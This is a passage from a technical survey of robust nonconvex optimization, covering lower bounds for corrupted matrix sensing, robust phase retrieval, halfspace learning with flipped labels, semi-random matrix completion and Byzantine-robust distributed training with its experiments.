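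Li and colleagues give evidence for this with a lower bound for statistical-query algorithms. Such an algorithm requests averages over the data, and computing one to within a tolerance t takes about 1/t² examples. The bound concerns rank-one matrices M* = uuᵀ with noise of constant size. For a fixed ε and any c between 0 and 1/2, an algorithm that finds u to within order ε^(1/4) must either request roughly 2^(d^c) averages or request one with tolerance of order 1/d^(1−2c). An average that precise takes about d^(2−4c) examples, which is close to d² for small c.

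In the proof, u has length of order ε^(1/4) and points in a secret direction v. For a clean example with a given y, the matrix A is almost standard Gaussian, except that its mean is shifted by order √ε·y along vvᵀ. The adversary cancels this shift by adding examples on the opposite side. Large values of y need more planted examples, but such values are rare enough that the total stays within ε. The average of A for a given y then does not depend on v, so an algorithm has to use finer statistics to find v.

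Two random directions v and v′ have an inner product of about 1/√d, so the matrices vvᵀ and v′v′ᵀ have an inner product of about 1/d. Once the averages cancel, the correlation between the two corrupted distributions is of order 1/d². Detecting a correlation this small requires a tolerance of about 1/d, and therefore about d² examples.

Li and colleagues also describe an attack in which the adversary plants examples made by adding a multiple of −M* to ordinary Gaussian matrices, so that the average of yA over the whole dataset is close to zero. For ε = 0.1, the added part has length at most 20. A Gaussian matrix with d = 1,000 has length about 1,000, and the added part increases this by at most about 0.2 because it is nearly perpendicular to the rest. The length of a clean matrix already varies by about 0.7, so a simple filter on length doesn't expose the planted examples.

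The lower bound is weakest for the small fractions that the nonconvex algorithm tolerates. The tolerance in the theorem includes a factor exponential in 1/√ε. If the hidden constant in the exponent is 1, the bound is vacuous until d exceeds about 24 for ε = 0.1, 22,000 for ε = 0.01 and 10⁹⁴ for ε = 1/46,656. Other work also suggests that efficient algorithms need fewer examples when ε is smaller. For the related task of learning an unknown Gaussian from corrupted data, *SoS Certificates for Sparse Singular Values and Their Applications* (2024) cites evidence that they need more than about d²ε² + d examples. For d = 10,000 and ε = 0.01, this is 20,000 examples, compared with 100 million for d².

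The hard example also contains noise, so the theorem does not directly cover exact recovery from noiseless measurements, and some algorithms outside the statistical-query class rely on noiseless data. *A Computational Transition for Detecting Multivariate Shuffled Linear Regression by Low-Degree Polynomials* (2025) discusses a regression problem with scrambled labels where one such algorithm, based on lattices, succeeds and low-degree polynomials fail. Lower bounds for low-degree polynomials often accompany those for statistical queries. *Low-Degree Method Fails to Predict Robust Subspace Recovery* (2026) reports a failure of the low-degree method on a problem in robust statistics. The d² bound is therefore good evidence about standard methods on noisy data, but it does not prove that every fast algorithm needs d² examples.

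### Replacing the Hessian with a good start

Later work on phase retrieval does not need the Hessian because it finds a starting point close to the solution. Phase retrieval resembles rank-one matrix sensing, except that each sensing matrix is A = aaᵀ for a Gaussian vector a with d entries. The unknown matrix is xxᵀ, so each measurement is y = (a·x)² plus noise.

Buna and Rebeschini (2025), in *Robust Gradient Descent for Phase Retrieval*, obtained a starting point from the covariance matrix of the vectors ya, because the matrix's top eigenvector is parallel to x. Their robust estimate of this matrix took exponential time to compute. Das and Batra (2026), in *Tractable Gaussian Phase Retrieval with Heavy Tails and Adversarial Corruption*, observed that the starting point requires only the top eigenvector and found it in polynomial time. They bounded the data by discarding every vector ya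 longer than a cutoff of order √d, then applied a robust form of principal component analysis.

The resulting starting point lies within ‖x‖/9 of x or −x. The clean objective is strongly convex near each of these points, so robust gradient descent can then reach a final error of order τ√ε/‖x‖. For a fixed ε, the method needs on the order of d examples, up to logarithmic factors. The fraction of corrupted examples it tolerates depends on the noise relative to the signal but not on d. The d² lower bound does not apply because it assumes sensing matrices with d² independent entries, whereas each example here has only d.

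This shortcut depends on a formula that links a simple statistic of the data to the solution. Das and Batra describe robust initialisation as the key and poorly understood part of nonconvex methods that need few examples. Li and colleagues' general theorem doesn't need such a formula, but it requires estimating all D² entries of the Hessian.

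## Classification and phase retrieval where stationary points are good solutions

Some problems need no estimate of the Hessian because their structure links a small gradient to a good solution. When an adversary flips labels in the training data of a linear classifier, gradient descent on the corrupted loss still finds a good classifier without any filter. In phase retrieval, a good starting point keeps training away from the bad stationary points. But such structure can be fragile. In matrix completion, an adversary can create a bad local minimum by adding only correct data.

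### Linear classifiers with flipped labels

A halfspace is a classifier that predicts sign(w·x), where w has length 1. Suppose the clean labels come from a halfspace w* and an adversary flips a fraction ε of them but leaves the inputs unchanged. *Non-Convex SGD Learns Halfspaces with Adversarial Label Noise* (Diakonikolas, Tzamos and colleagues, 2020) proves that stochastic gradient descent finds a halfspace with an error of order ε. If no halfspace fits the clean labels, the error is still within a constant factor of the best halfspace's.

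Gradient descent can't minimise the number of errors directly, because that number doesn't change under a small enough change in w. The method therefore minimises a smooth version, the average over the received data of

S(−y(w·x)), where S(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t/s)).

Far from the decision boundary, this surrogate loss is close to 0 for correctly classified inputs and close to 1 for misclassified ones. Only inputs within about s of the boundary contribute much to the gradient. The loss is nonconvex because it levels off for badly misclassified inputs.

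Let θ be the angle between w and w*. If θ is several times larger than s, nearly all the clean examples close to w's boundary pull w towards w*. Flipped labels pull the other way, but they make up only a fraction ε of the data, whereas the band of width s around the boundary contains a fraction of order s. If s is a large enough multiple of ε, the net pull is towards w*.

For standard Gaussian inputs, the clean gradient has length at least 0.29 whenever sin θ ≥ 4s, and the flipped labels change it by at most 0.52√(ε/s) by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality. With s = 4ε, that change is at most 0.26, so the gradient of the corrupted loss has length at least 0.03 wherever sin θ ≥ 16ε. For ε = 0.01, every stationary point therefore lies within about 9 degrees of w* or −w*. Two halfspaces at an angle θ disagree on a fraction θ/π of Gaussian inputs, so a stationary point near w* misclassifies at most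 about 5% of clean inputs.

If the width s is too small, the adversary can flip every label in the band, and if it is too large, the gradient can vanish at a larger angle from w*. Since ε is usually unknown, the algorithm tries a range of widths.

Stationary points near −w* misclassify almost every input. The algorithm therefore keeps every w it visits and chooses the one with the fewest errors on an additional sample. Adding −w to the list for each w can ensure that the list contains a good candidate. To reach a final error of order ε plus a chosen accuracy α, the algorithm needs on the order of d/α⁴ examples, up to logarithmic factors. A small gradient here bounds the classification error itself, apart from the choice of sign, whereas the PL condition would have bounded only the surrogate loss.

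### What the inputs must look like

The proof requires inputs with mean zero and variance 1 in every direction. In addition, the projection of the inputs onto any plane must have a density with two properties:

- It is at least 1/U within a distance R of the origin, so there are clean examples near every decision boundary.
- It is bounded and falls off fast enough with distance, so halfspaces at a small angle disagree on few inputs.

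Gaussian and other log-concave distributions qualify, as do many heavy-tailed ones. Distributions with two clusters separated by an empty gap do not qualify, even though the clusters are easy to classify. Distributions whose features take only a few values do not qualify either. *A Fully Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Robustly Learning Halfspaces over the Hypercube* (2025) gives a different algorithm for inputs whose features are all ±1.

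The constants in the general proof are so large that, for Gaussian inputs, the bound is useful only if ε is below about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰, so the direct calculation above is a better guide to that case. Without some assumption on the inputs, doing even slightly better than guessing is computationally intractable. An efficient algorithm probably can't remove the constant factor. Diakonikolas and colleagues cite evidence that matching the best halfspace to within α takes time exponential in 1/α, even for Gaussian inputs.

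The guarantee also fails if the adversary can change inputs. A w perpendicular to w* is wrong half the time, and with s = 4ε the clean gradient there has length about 0.32. If an attacker replaces a fraction ε of the examples with the input 5w*, labelled −1, the replacements lie on w's decision boundary and their gradients almost exactly cancel the clean one. Placing them slightly further out creates a local minimum. Protection against this attack requires robust gradient estimates as well as a suitable loss.

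### Why convex losses do worse

A convex loss that increases with the size of a mistake can't level off, so a mislabelled input far from the boundary strongly influences w. Diakonikolas and colleagues construct a single pattern of flipped labels, mostly on distant inputs, that works against every loss that is a nondecreasing convex function of −y(w·x). For Gaussian inputs, minimising any such loss gives an error of at least order ε√(ln(1/ε)). If the probability that an input's norm exceeds Z falls like Z^(−p), for p > 2, the error is at least of order ε^(1−1/p).

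The linear loss −y(w·x) shows how large the difference is. Its minimiser among vectors of length 1 points along the average of yx, and flipping a label changes this average by twice the input divided by the number of examples. For Gaussian inputs and ε = 0.01, the worst choice of flips makes the classifier wrong on about 2% of clean inputs, below the 5% bound for the sigmoid loss. At ε = 10⁻⁶, the error is about four times ε. The logarithm therefore matters little for Gaussian data at realistic levels of corruption. The difference can be large for heavy-tailed data. For p = 3 and ε = 10⁻⁶, the lower bound for convex losses is of order 10⁻⁴, a hundred times ε, ignoring constants.

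The result applies only to classification. For a ReLU, which outputs max(0, w·x), earlier work cited in the same paper showed that minimizing a convex surrogate does achieve an error within a constant factor of the best possible.

### What initialization supplies in phase retrieval

In phase retrieval, where each measurement is y = (a·x)² plus noise, the usual objective is

F(w) = average of ¼((a·w)² − y)² over clean data.

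Besides the solutions x and −x, the phase retrieval loss has stationary points at w = 0, which is a local maximum, and at every vector of length ‖x‖/√3 perpendicular to x. The perpendicular ones are saddle points with excess loss 0.67‖x‖⁴, only slightly below the 0.75‖x‖⁴ at w = 0.

A random start in high dimensions is vulnerable to corruption because it is nearly perpendicular to x. Its component along x is only about 1/√d of its length, so near the saddle points the clean gradient towards x is of order ‖x‖³/√d. Corruption can change the gradient estimate by order ‖x‖³√ε, which is enough to cancel the clean gradient towards x once ε exceeds order 1/d.

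With the plain loss, corruption can remove the solutions. *A Sample Efficient Alternating Minimization-based Algorithm For Robust Phase Retrieval* (2024) analyses additive measurement errors with average η. If η is above −3‖x‖², the minima move to ±x√(1 + η/(3‖x‖²)). Otherwise, the only minimum is at zero. An attacker can cause this by lowering 1% of the measurements by 300‖x‖² each.

Buna and Rebeschini avoid both problems by starting within ‖x‖/9 of x or −x and estimating the gradient robustly. Near x, the curvature of F is between about 1.3‖x‖² and 8.1‖x‖² in every direction, so descent moves steadily towards x. (The lower limit of 4‖x‖² in their lemma is too high, since the curvature at x is only 2‖x‖² in directions perpendicular to x. Correcting it gives slower convergence but doesn't change the argument.) As in noiseless matrix sensing, the gradient spread shrinks with the distance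 to the solution, except for the part due to noise. If the noise has a standard deviation of a tenth of ‖x‖² and ε = 0.01, the final error is about 1% of ‖x‖, ignoring constants and sampling error.

Finding the starting point is harder than running the descent. The average of y·aaᵀ has x as its top eigenvector, and a robust mean estimator can estimate this matrix efficiently one column at a time. But the errors in the d columns add up, so the method tolerates only a corrupted fraction of order 1/d and needs on the order of d² log d examples. For d = 1,000, that means about 0.1% corruption and seven million examples, again ignoring constants. Das and Batra's method, described in the previous section, avoids both limits.

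The method also works if the noise has an unknown mean. Subtracting one measurement from another and halving the result gives

(y − y′)/2 = (b·x)(c·x) + noise with mean zero,

where b = (a + a′)/√2 and c = (a − a′)/√2 are independent Gaussian vectors. The price is that the corrupted fraction can double, because one bad measurement spoils a pair.

### Regression with outliers

With a suitable loss, some regression problems don't need a good starting point. Davis and Drusvyatskiy (2018), in *Graphical Convergence of Subgradients in Nonconvex Optimization and Learning*, consider measurements y = g(w*·x), where g is a known increasing function and a fraction ε of the y values are outliers. They minimise the average of |g(w·x) − y|. Under this loss, an outlier's pull on w doesn't grow with its error. The clean examples all pull w towards w*, and they outweigh the outliers if the outliers are few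 enough.

Suppose the slope of g always lies between c and C. For Gaussian inputs, the theorem holds for any ε below about 0.4c/C, which is 40% if g is linear and 20% if its slope varies by a factor of two. With enough examples, every point in the search region either has a gradient longer than a fixed constant or lies within order √(d/N) of w*, a distance that goes to zero as N grows. The loss has kinks, so the precise statement uses subgradients, which generalise gradients to such functions.

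This is possible because the clean measurements are noiseless and the adversary is weaker than in ε-contamination. The adversary can choose the outliers' values, even making them consistent with a different w, but outliers occur independently of x. The slope condition also excludes the ReLU, which is flat for negative inputs, and the sigmoid, whose slope approaches zero.

### How correct data can create a bad minimum

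Whether a matrix problem has a benign landscape depends on which measurements the algorithm receives, even if all of them are correct. In matrix completion, the task is to recover a low-rank matrix M* from some of its entries. If each entry is revealed independently with the same, sufficiently high probability, all local minima of a standard nonconvex objective are global. *Non-Convex Matrix Completion Against a Semi-Random Adversary* (Cheng and Ge, 2018) studies the semi-random model, in which an adversary reveals additional entries, all with their true values.

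In their example, M* is an n × n matrix of ones, so the correct answer is M* = uuᵀ with every entry of u equal to 1. Split the rows and columns into two halves. The adversary reveals entries within a half γ times as often as entries that link the two halves. If u equals u₁ on the first half and u₂ on the second, the expected loss is proportional to

γ(u₁² − 1)² + γ(u₂² − 1)² + 2(u₁u₂ − 1)².

For γ = 9.5, this objective has a local minimum near u₁ = 0.9, u₂ = −0.9. The recovered matrix then has 0.81 in half its entries and −0.81 in the other half, where the true value is 1. To reach the correct answer, u₂ would have to pass through zero, which the heavily weighted terms within the halves penalise. Cheng and Ge prove that the minimum exists for γ between about 5.8 and 9.5, and a direct calculation of the Hessian extends this to every γ above 3.

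The convex approach finds the matrix with the smallest nuclear norm (the sum of its singular values) that agrees with all the revealed entries. Extra correct entries do not harm it, because each one adds a constraint that the true matrix M* already satisfies. The nonconvex loss is also still zero at M*, but the new entries change its shape elsewhere.

Starting from the top singular vectors of the revealed matrix, as many methods do, isn't guaranteed to help either. Cheng and Ge give a rank-two example in which the adversary reveals half the entries twice as often as the rest, and one of the top two singular vectors is then perpendicular to the correct subspace.

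In the example with two halves, the adversary has to supply more than half of the data, because a share (γ − 1)/(γ + 1) of the revealed entries is extra. In matrix sensing, a small fraction can be enough, because sensing matrices can have large entries. Let M* be the 2 × 2 matrix of ones, and let 1% of the sensing matrices have a single nonzero entry, equal to 30, on the diagonal. Their measurements are all correct, but these matrices raise the weight of the diagonal to γ = 5.5 and create a local minimum near (0.83, −0.83). When ε is small enough, Li and colleagues avoid such minima by following robust estimates of the clean objective.

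### Repairing the landscape by reweighting

Cheng and Ge repair matrix completion by weighting each revealed entry before training. They treat the entries as links between rows and columns, and choose weights that make the network's eigenvalues resemble those of a network linking every row to every column. Suitable weights exist, since giving the original random entries weight 1 and the extra ones weight 0 would work. The algorithm finds weights that work nearly as well without knowing which entries are extra. Counting entries per row or column would not be enough, because these counts are all equal in the counterexamples.

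After reweighting, every local minimum is close to M*, but not exactly equal to it. The required probability of revealing an entry grows with the sixth powers of the rank and of the condition number, the ratio of M*'s largest to its smallest nonzero singular value. For a square matrix with rank 2, condition number 2 and a squared relative error of 10%, the formula gives a required probability above 1 even with a million rows, the most favourable value of its other parameter and the constant left out. The theorem therefore explains why the repair works but doesn't cover matrices of ordinary size. *Semi-Random Noisy and One-Bit Matrix Completion via Nonconvex Optimization* (Gao, Chen and Cheng, 2026) extends the same preprocessing to noisy entries and to entries that provide only one bit of information.

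For matrix sensing, a single set of weights would have to make the measurements approximately preserve the size of every low-rank matrix, which is NP-hard to check. Gao and Cheng instead compute new weights at every step, which only have to ensure that the next gradient step makes progress from the current estimate. This is easy to check. The method recovers M* to any accuracy if the data contains a hidden set of Gaussian sensing matrices of order dr in number, up to logarithmic factors, even if the adversary chose most of the others. It still requires every measurement to be correct.

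### From a single neuron towards networks

A neuron computes g(w·x) for some activation function g, so a halfspace is a neuron whose activation is a step. If g is also unknown, the problem is called learning a single-index model. *Robustly Learning Monotone Single-Index Models* (Wang, Zarifis and colleagues, 2025) gives the first efficient algorithm that comes within a constant factor of the best squared error for essentially every increasing activation. The algorithm requires Gaussian inputs and allows adversarial labels. Its updates follow a specially constructed vector field instead of the gradient of a loss, so the result doesn't show that ordinary training would succeed.

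Even one neuron can have bad stationary points. If w has length 1 and t = 5, the thresholded ReLU max(0, w·x − t) is active on only about three in ten million Gaussian inputs, so it predicts zero nearly everywhere and its gradient is almost zero. *Robust Regression of General ReLUs with Queries* (2026) studies robust learning of ReLUs when the algorithm can also make queries.

Most of these results allow corruption only in the labels. *Convex Basins in Single-Index Model Loss Landscapes* (2026) addresses strong contamination and uses regions where the loss is convex. Phase retrieval, where g(t) = t², follows the same pattern.

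The next step towards networks is a multi-index model, whose output depends on the input only through K directions. A network with K neurons in its first layer has this form. *Robust Learning of Multi-index Models via Iterative Subspace Approximation* (2025) gives an algorithm for a broad family of such models with Gaussian inputs and noisy labels, and *Algorithms and SQ Lower Bounds for Robustly Learning Real-valued Multi-index Models* (2025) treats models with real-valued outputs. These models are still far from large networks, which have thousands of neurons per layer and inputs that are not Gaussian. Even for linear classifiers with K classes and purely random label errors, the first paper reports that no known algorithm runs in time polynomial in both d and K.

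## Distributed training with dishonest workers

Whether distributed training has an error floor depends largely on whether the honest workers' data comes from the same distribution. If they all draw fresh examples from one distribution, training for longer can make the clean gradient arbitrarily small, even if almost half of the workers are Byzantine. If each honest worker draws from a different distribution, the error has a floor that longer training can't remove.

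As before, b of the n workers are Byzantine, ε = b/n, and F is the average of the honest workers' losses. In this section, σ² bounds the average squared distance between an honest worker's noisy gradient and that worker's true gradient. Here σ² covers the total variance across all d directions, so it can be as large as d times the square of the spread used so far.

### How a server catches a persistent bias

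Allen-Zhu and colleagues designed SafeguardSGD for honest workers who share one distribution. It is ordinary stochastic gradient descent with a check on each worker's past messages. The server starts with a list of all n workers and repeats four steps:

1. Collect a gradient from every worker on the list and add it to that worker's two running sums. One sum covers a short window of steps and the other a longer window, and each restarts from zero when its window ends.
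2. For each window, pick a reference worker whose sum lies within a set threshold of the sums of more than n/2 workers.
3. Permanently remove every worker whose sum, in either window, is more than twice the threshold away from the reference worker's sum.
4. Update w with the average of the gradients collected in step 1, plus a little random noise to help escape saddle points.

The thresholds grow with the square root of the window's length, because the noise in honest workers' gradients accumulates at that rate. Suppose each honest gradient has an independent random error of length at most 1. Over T steps these errors partly cancel, and their sum has a typical length of at most √T. A dishonest worker who adds the same bias of 0.1 at every step accumulates 0.1T. After 100 steps, both totals are 10. After 10,000 steps, the noise has reached 100 and the bias 1,000. The proof uses thresholds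 much larger than these typical noise totals. With its constants, ten workers and a failure probability of 1%, the server is sure to remove this worker only if the window is about two million steps long.

A dishonest worker can stay on the list by keeping its total error in each window below the threshold. Its average error per step is then of order 1/√T, which shrinks as the window grows.

The windows have to restart, because otherwise a worker could behave honestly for most of the run and then send large errors without exceeding the limit on its total. Allen-Zhu and colleagues showed this with an earlier algorithm for convex problems that keeps one sum for the whole run. Four of ten workers behaved honestly except during five consecutive passes through the data, when they multiplied their gradients by −5. Their total error stayed within the range of an honest worker's, so the algorithm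 did not remove them. When the attack came early in training, the network's weights diverged within a single pass.

### Why the floor vanishes

Let e_t be the error in the server's average gradient at step t, from both honest noise and dishonest workers. A step of size η changes the loss by about −η‖∇F(w)‖² − η∇F(w)·e_t. If the clean gradient stayed the same throughout a window of T steps, the errors could raise the loss by at most η‖∇F(w)‖ times the length of their sum. The check keeps that length to order √T, while the decrease in loss from the first term grows in proportion to T.

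The clean gradient does change, however, and dishonest workers can time their errors to match it. The proof deals with this by tracing the change back to earlier errors. To see the idea, suppose the Hessian is the identity matrix. The errors before step t have then changed the gradient by −η(e₁ + … + e_{t−1}), and the resulting increase in the loss over the window is

η² × (sum of e_k·e_t over all pairs k < t) ≤ (η²/2)‖e₁ + … + e_T‖².

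The check limits the right-hand side to order η²(ε² + 1/n)T, up to logarithmic factors. The term ε² comes from the dishonest workers and 1/n from honest noise. Dividing by ηT gives

average of ‖∇F(w)‖² ≤ order (F(w₀) − F*)/(ηT) + η(ε² + 1/n),

where T is now the length of the whole run. In robust gradient descent, the last term was Δ², whatever the step size. Here it is proportional to η, so smaller steps reduce it as far as one likes. To reach a clean gradient of length α, SafeguardSGD needs a number of steps of order

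(ε² + 1/n)(F(w₀) − F*)/α⁴,

up to logarithmic factors, if the noise bound and the smoothness constants of F and its Hessian are all 1. With 100 workers, the factor in front is 0.01 if all are honest and 0.02 if ten are Byzantine, so ten dishonest workers double the training time. A single honest worker on its own would have a factor of 1. If 40% of the workers are Byzantine, the factor cannot fall below 0.16, however many workers join.

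The full algorithm needs d times as many steps to also reach its curvature guarantee of −√α. Both bounds hold at a constant fraction of the points visited.

For this kind of check, the server needs fresh examples, and the corruption must keep coming from the same workers. A fixed corrupted dataset does not allow it, because repeated passes over the same examples never average out the noise.

### Rules that ignore history

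Many aggregation rules, such as the coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean, use only the current step's messages. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, prove that such rules cannot guarantee an arbitrarily small error. Their theorem covers every algorithm whose output does not change when the workers' names are reshuffled at each step. For any such algorithm, there is a strongly convex problem on which its expected excess loss is at least of order εσ²/μ, where μ is the strong convexity constant.

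The two clean distributions that limit robust mean estimation also explain this floor. Under distribution A, every honest gradient is the same. Under B, each worker draws a far value with probability ε/2. If the clean distribution is A, the Byzantine workers can send as many far values at each step as B would have produced among all n workers. The server can then distinguish A from B only if it knows which worker sent each gradient, because under A the far values always come from the same b Byzantine workers, whereas under B every worker eventually sends one.

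The number of far values needed varies from step to step and must never exceed b. The theorem therefore requires b to be at least 4(1 + ln t) for t steps, which means at least 60 Byzantine workers for a million steps. It does not cover small groups of workers, although the experiments below show that memoryless rules can fail there too.

If the adversary can choose different workers to corrupt at each step, a worker's identity carries no information about whether it is currently honest, and the lower bound applies to every algorithm. SafeguardSGD tolerates a limited version of this by putting all workers back on the list at the end of each long window, as long as workers switch between honest and dishonest only between windows. *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning* (Dorfman, Yehya and Levy, 2024) allows changes at any time. Its method draws a random batch size at each step, usually small but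 occasionally large, and combines the aggregated gradients so that the bias is as low as with a batch of T examples. It nearly matches the convergence rate for a fixed set of dishonest workers if the number of steps at which the set changes is at most of order √T. Using batches of T examples at every step would also remove the bias, but each worker would compute T² gradients instead of about T log T.

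### Momentum as memory

Instead of keeping records at the server, Karimireddy and colleagues have each worker send a running average of its own gradients, known as momentum:

mᵢ ← (1 − β)gᵢ + βmᵢ.

Here gᵢ is worker i's latest gradient and β is a number just below 1. The server then applies a robust aggregation rule to these averages. With β = 0.99, each average covers roughly the last 100 gradients, which reduces honest workers' noise from σ to about 0.07σ. Averaging does not shrink a persistent bias, so a bias introduced by dishonest workers becomes easier to distinguish from the noise.

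If β approaches 1 and the step size approaches 0 at the right rate, the average of ‖∇F(w)‖² over T steps is of order σ√((1/n + ε)/T), which again goes to zero as T grows. The number of steps needed for a given accuracy is proportional to 1/n + ε, compared with 1/n + ε² for SafeguardSGD. For 100 workers, ten of them Byzantine, these factors are 0.11 and 0.02.

The difference comes from the two proofs' assumptions about the noise. SafeguardSGD's proof requires every honest worker's gradient to lie within a fixed distance of the true one. Karimireddy and colleagues assume only a bounded variance, so an honest worker can send one enormous gradient in an entire run. Dishonest workers can imitate such rare events. Farhadkhani and colleagues use this to prove that, under a variance bound alone, the factor 1/n + ε is unavoidable even for a simple quadratic loss.

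Karimireddy and colleagues object that SafeguardSGD's assumption excludes even Gaussian noise. Allen-Zhu and colleagues reply in part with a remark that their results extend to noise with Gaussian-like tails, with additional logarithmic factors. Their theorem does not cover heavier tails. The momentum result guarantees only a small gradient, so training may end at a saddle point.

### Attacks on an image classifier

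Allen-Zhu and colleagues tested SafeguardSGD by training ResNet-20, a small image-recognition network, on CIFAR-10, a dataset of photographs in ten classes. They used ten workers, four of them dishonest, and made 140 passes through the data. The windows lasted one and six passes. They left out the added random noise and set the thresholds from the observed distances between workers, so the experiment tests the idea more than the exact theorem. Training on the honest workers' gradients alone gave a test accuracy of 91.7%.

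The comparison included four memoryless rules. The geometric median picks the gradient with the smallest total distance to the others, while Krum picks the one closest to its nearest neighbours. Zeno scores each gradient by how much it lowers the loss on a few examples held by the server. Krum can't tolerate four dishonest workers out of ten, so its column shows results with three.

| Attack | SafeguardSGD | Coordinate-wise median | Geometric median | Krum | Zeno |
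|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small shift hidden in the noise | 91.8% | 21.4% | 22.0% | 22.4% | 33.4% |
| Reversed gradients | 92.1% | 22.0% | 59.7% | 70.9% | 22.4% |
| Gradients 1,000 steps old | 91.4% | 29.4% | 74.4% | 79.3% | 77.3% |
| Gradients from wrong labels | 92.4% | 31.9% | 83.1% | 83.5% | 91.7% |
| Reversed gradients times 0.6 | 89.3% | 21.4% | 23.1% | 28.7% | 74.5% |

In the first attack, the dishonest workers sent the average gradient shifted by 0.3 standard deviations in every coordinate. No single message looked unusual, but SafeguardSGD removed all four dishonest workers within 150 steps. At step 100, the honest workers' sums were between 5.3 and 6.3 apart, while honest and dishonest sums were at least 12.5 apart. The √T argument predicts a ratio of about 2.2 between these distances if the dishonest messages contain no noise, which fits the figures well.

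The plain average of all ten workers' gradients reached 81.4% against reversed gradients, more than any of the four memoryless rules. Rules that use only one or a few gradients, or the middle value of each coordinate, discard much of the honest workers' information.

The last attack was designed to stay just below SafeguardSGD's thresholds, and the server removed no workers. Accuracy fell by 2.4 points on CIFAR-10 and from 68% to 60% on CIFAR-100. Undetected workers can therefore do noticeable damage in a run of ordinary length, even though their effect vanishes in the limit. When the attackers used a factor of 0.7 instead, the server caught some of them and accuracy on CIFAR-10 recovered to 92.1%.

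Karimireddy and colleagues trained the same network with 25 workers. Five workers were dishonest in most attacks, and eleven were dishonest in one. Momentum generally improved all five aggregation rules they tried, especially against attacks that hide small errors in the noise.

### When honest workers have different data

All these defences rely on honest workers' gradients agreeing on average. This condition fails when the workers are hospitals with different patients or phones with different users. An honest worker with unusual data then sends gradients with a persistent bias, just as an attacker would.

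Suppose 17 workers fit a number w to their data with the loss ½(w − z)². Thirteen report z = 0 and four report z = 1. The clean objective has its minimum at 0 if the four are Byzantine, but at 4/13 if they are honest and four of the other thirteen are Byzantine. The server receives the same messages at every step in both cases, so keeping records doesn't help it tell them apart. Whatever w it chooses, the clean gradient has size at least 2/13, or about 0.15, in one of the two cases.

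Ruan and colleagues measure how much the honest workers differ with two constants, G and B. If Fᵢ is the loss of worker i, they assume that at every w

average of ‖∇Fᵢ(w) − ∇F(w)‖² over honest workers ≤ G² + B²‖∇F(w)‖².

G limits the disagreement at a stationary point of F, where the last term is zero. B allows the disagreement to grow with the clean gradient. If two honest workers have losses ½(w − 1)² and ½(w + 1)², their gradients are always 1 away from the average, so G = 1 and B = 0. If their losses are instead ¾w² and ¼w², the losses have the same minimum but differ in steepness, so G = 0 and B = ½. Many earlier analyses required B = 0, which fails even for simple least-squares regression when workers' inputs have different scales.

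### The size of the heterogeneity floor

The robustness coefficient κ describes how good an aggregation rule is. For any set of n − b honest messages, and whatever the other b messages are, the rule's output must satisfy

(distance from the honest average)² ≤ κ × (average squared distance of honest messages from their average).

The example with 17 workers gives a lower bound on κ. Given thirteen 0s and four 1s, the rule must return exactly 0, because the thirteen 0s might be the honest messages and they have no spread. If the honest messages are instead the four 1s and nine of the 0s, their average is 4/13, so the squared error is 16/169. Their average squared distance from that average is 36/169, so κ must be at least 16/36 = 4/9. The same calculation for b dishonest workers out of n gives κ ≥ b/(n − 2b).

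With exact local gradients, the floor follows from the one-step bound for inexact gradients. The squared error Δ² is now at most κG² + κB²‖∇F(w)‖², so a step of size 1/L gives

F(w') ≤ F(w) − [(1 − κB²)‖∇F(w)‖² − κG²]/(2L).

The loss is sure to fall as long as ‖∇F(w)‖² exceeds

κG²/(1 − κB²).

This is the floor on the squared gradient, and it requires κB² < 1. With 4 Byzantine workers out of 17 and the best possible κ of 4/9, B² must stay below 9/4. For G = 1, the floor is 0.44 if B = 0, 0.8 if B² = 1 and 4 if B² = 2. Real rules can have a larger κ. For the trimmed mean, the bound that Farhadkhani and colleagues use allows κ to be as large as 3.85 in this case, and a κ that large would require B² < 0.26.

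Ruan and colleagues prove a floor of the same order when workers use momentum and noisy gradients. (One displayed formula in the preprint swaps G and B, but the theorem is correct.) Without momentum, the floor is of order κ(G² + σ²)/(1 − κB²), so momentum removes the effect of noise but not the effect of differences between workers' data. The constants in the momentum theorem are much worse than in the calculation above. The theorem assumes κB² < 1/56, so even with κ = 4/9, B² must be below 0.04. Under the PL condition, the excess loss has a floor of order κG²/(μ(1 − κB²)).

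### Can a better analysis remove it?

Ruan and colleagues show that no analysis based only on κ, G and B can improve on the order of this floor. Their example has two workers, both honest, and an aggregation rule that deliberately makes the largest error κ allows. In a slightly adjusted version, F(w) = w²/2 and the workers' gradients are w + s and w − s, where

s = √κ·B²w + √(1 − κB²)·G.

These gradients satisfy the condition on G and B by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality. The rule always returns w − √κ·s, and training converges to the point where this is zero. There the squared clean gradient is exactly κG²/(1 − κB²). (The published version uses a fixed mix of the two terms in s, so its lower bound levels off as κB² approaches 1 and no longer matches the upper bound. Letting the mix depend on κB² closes the gap.)

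The example says little about the median or the trimmed mean, whose errors need not all point in the same harmful direction. For two honest workers with no attackers, the plain average would have no error at all. Ruan and colleagues also cite an earlier lower bound that holds for every deterministic algorithm, which is of order

bG²/(n − (2 + B²)b).

If κ takes its smallest possible value, b/(n − 2b), this is the same expression as their floor. A server using the best possible rule therefore can't improve on this order, but one with a larger κ might improve by switching to a rule with a smaller κ.

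Robust rules can reduce accuracy even when every worker is honest. If all 17 workers in the example are honest, the correct average is 4/17, but a robust rule still has to return 0. In one of Karimireddy and colleagues' tests, 16 honest workers each computed gradients from one handwritten digit at a time, and each digit class was half as common as the one before. The coordinate-wise median, the geometric median and Krum all stopped at about 75% accuracy, the share of the two most common digits, because they treated gradients from the rarer digits as outliers.

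### Separating noise from differences in data

Ruan and colleagues tested their predictions with 17 workers training a small network on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They varied how unevenly the digits were spread across workers and changed the noise by using batches of 1 or 64 examples. The aggregation rules were Krum, the trimmed mean, the coordinate-wise median and the geometric median. For comparison, they trained with the plain average of the honest workers' momentum.

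With very uneven data, large batches and no attackers, momentum made almost no difference, and all the robust rules did noticeably worse than the plain average. With similar data and a batch size of 1, training without momentum did much worse than the plain average, but with momentum it did nearly as well. Both results fit the theory, in which momentum removes only the part of the floor caused by noise.

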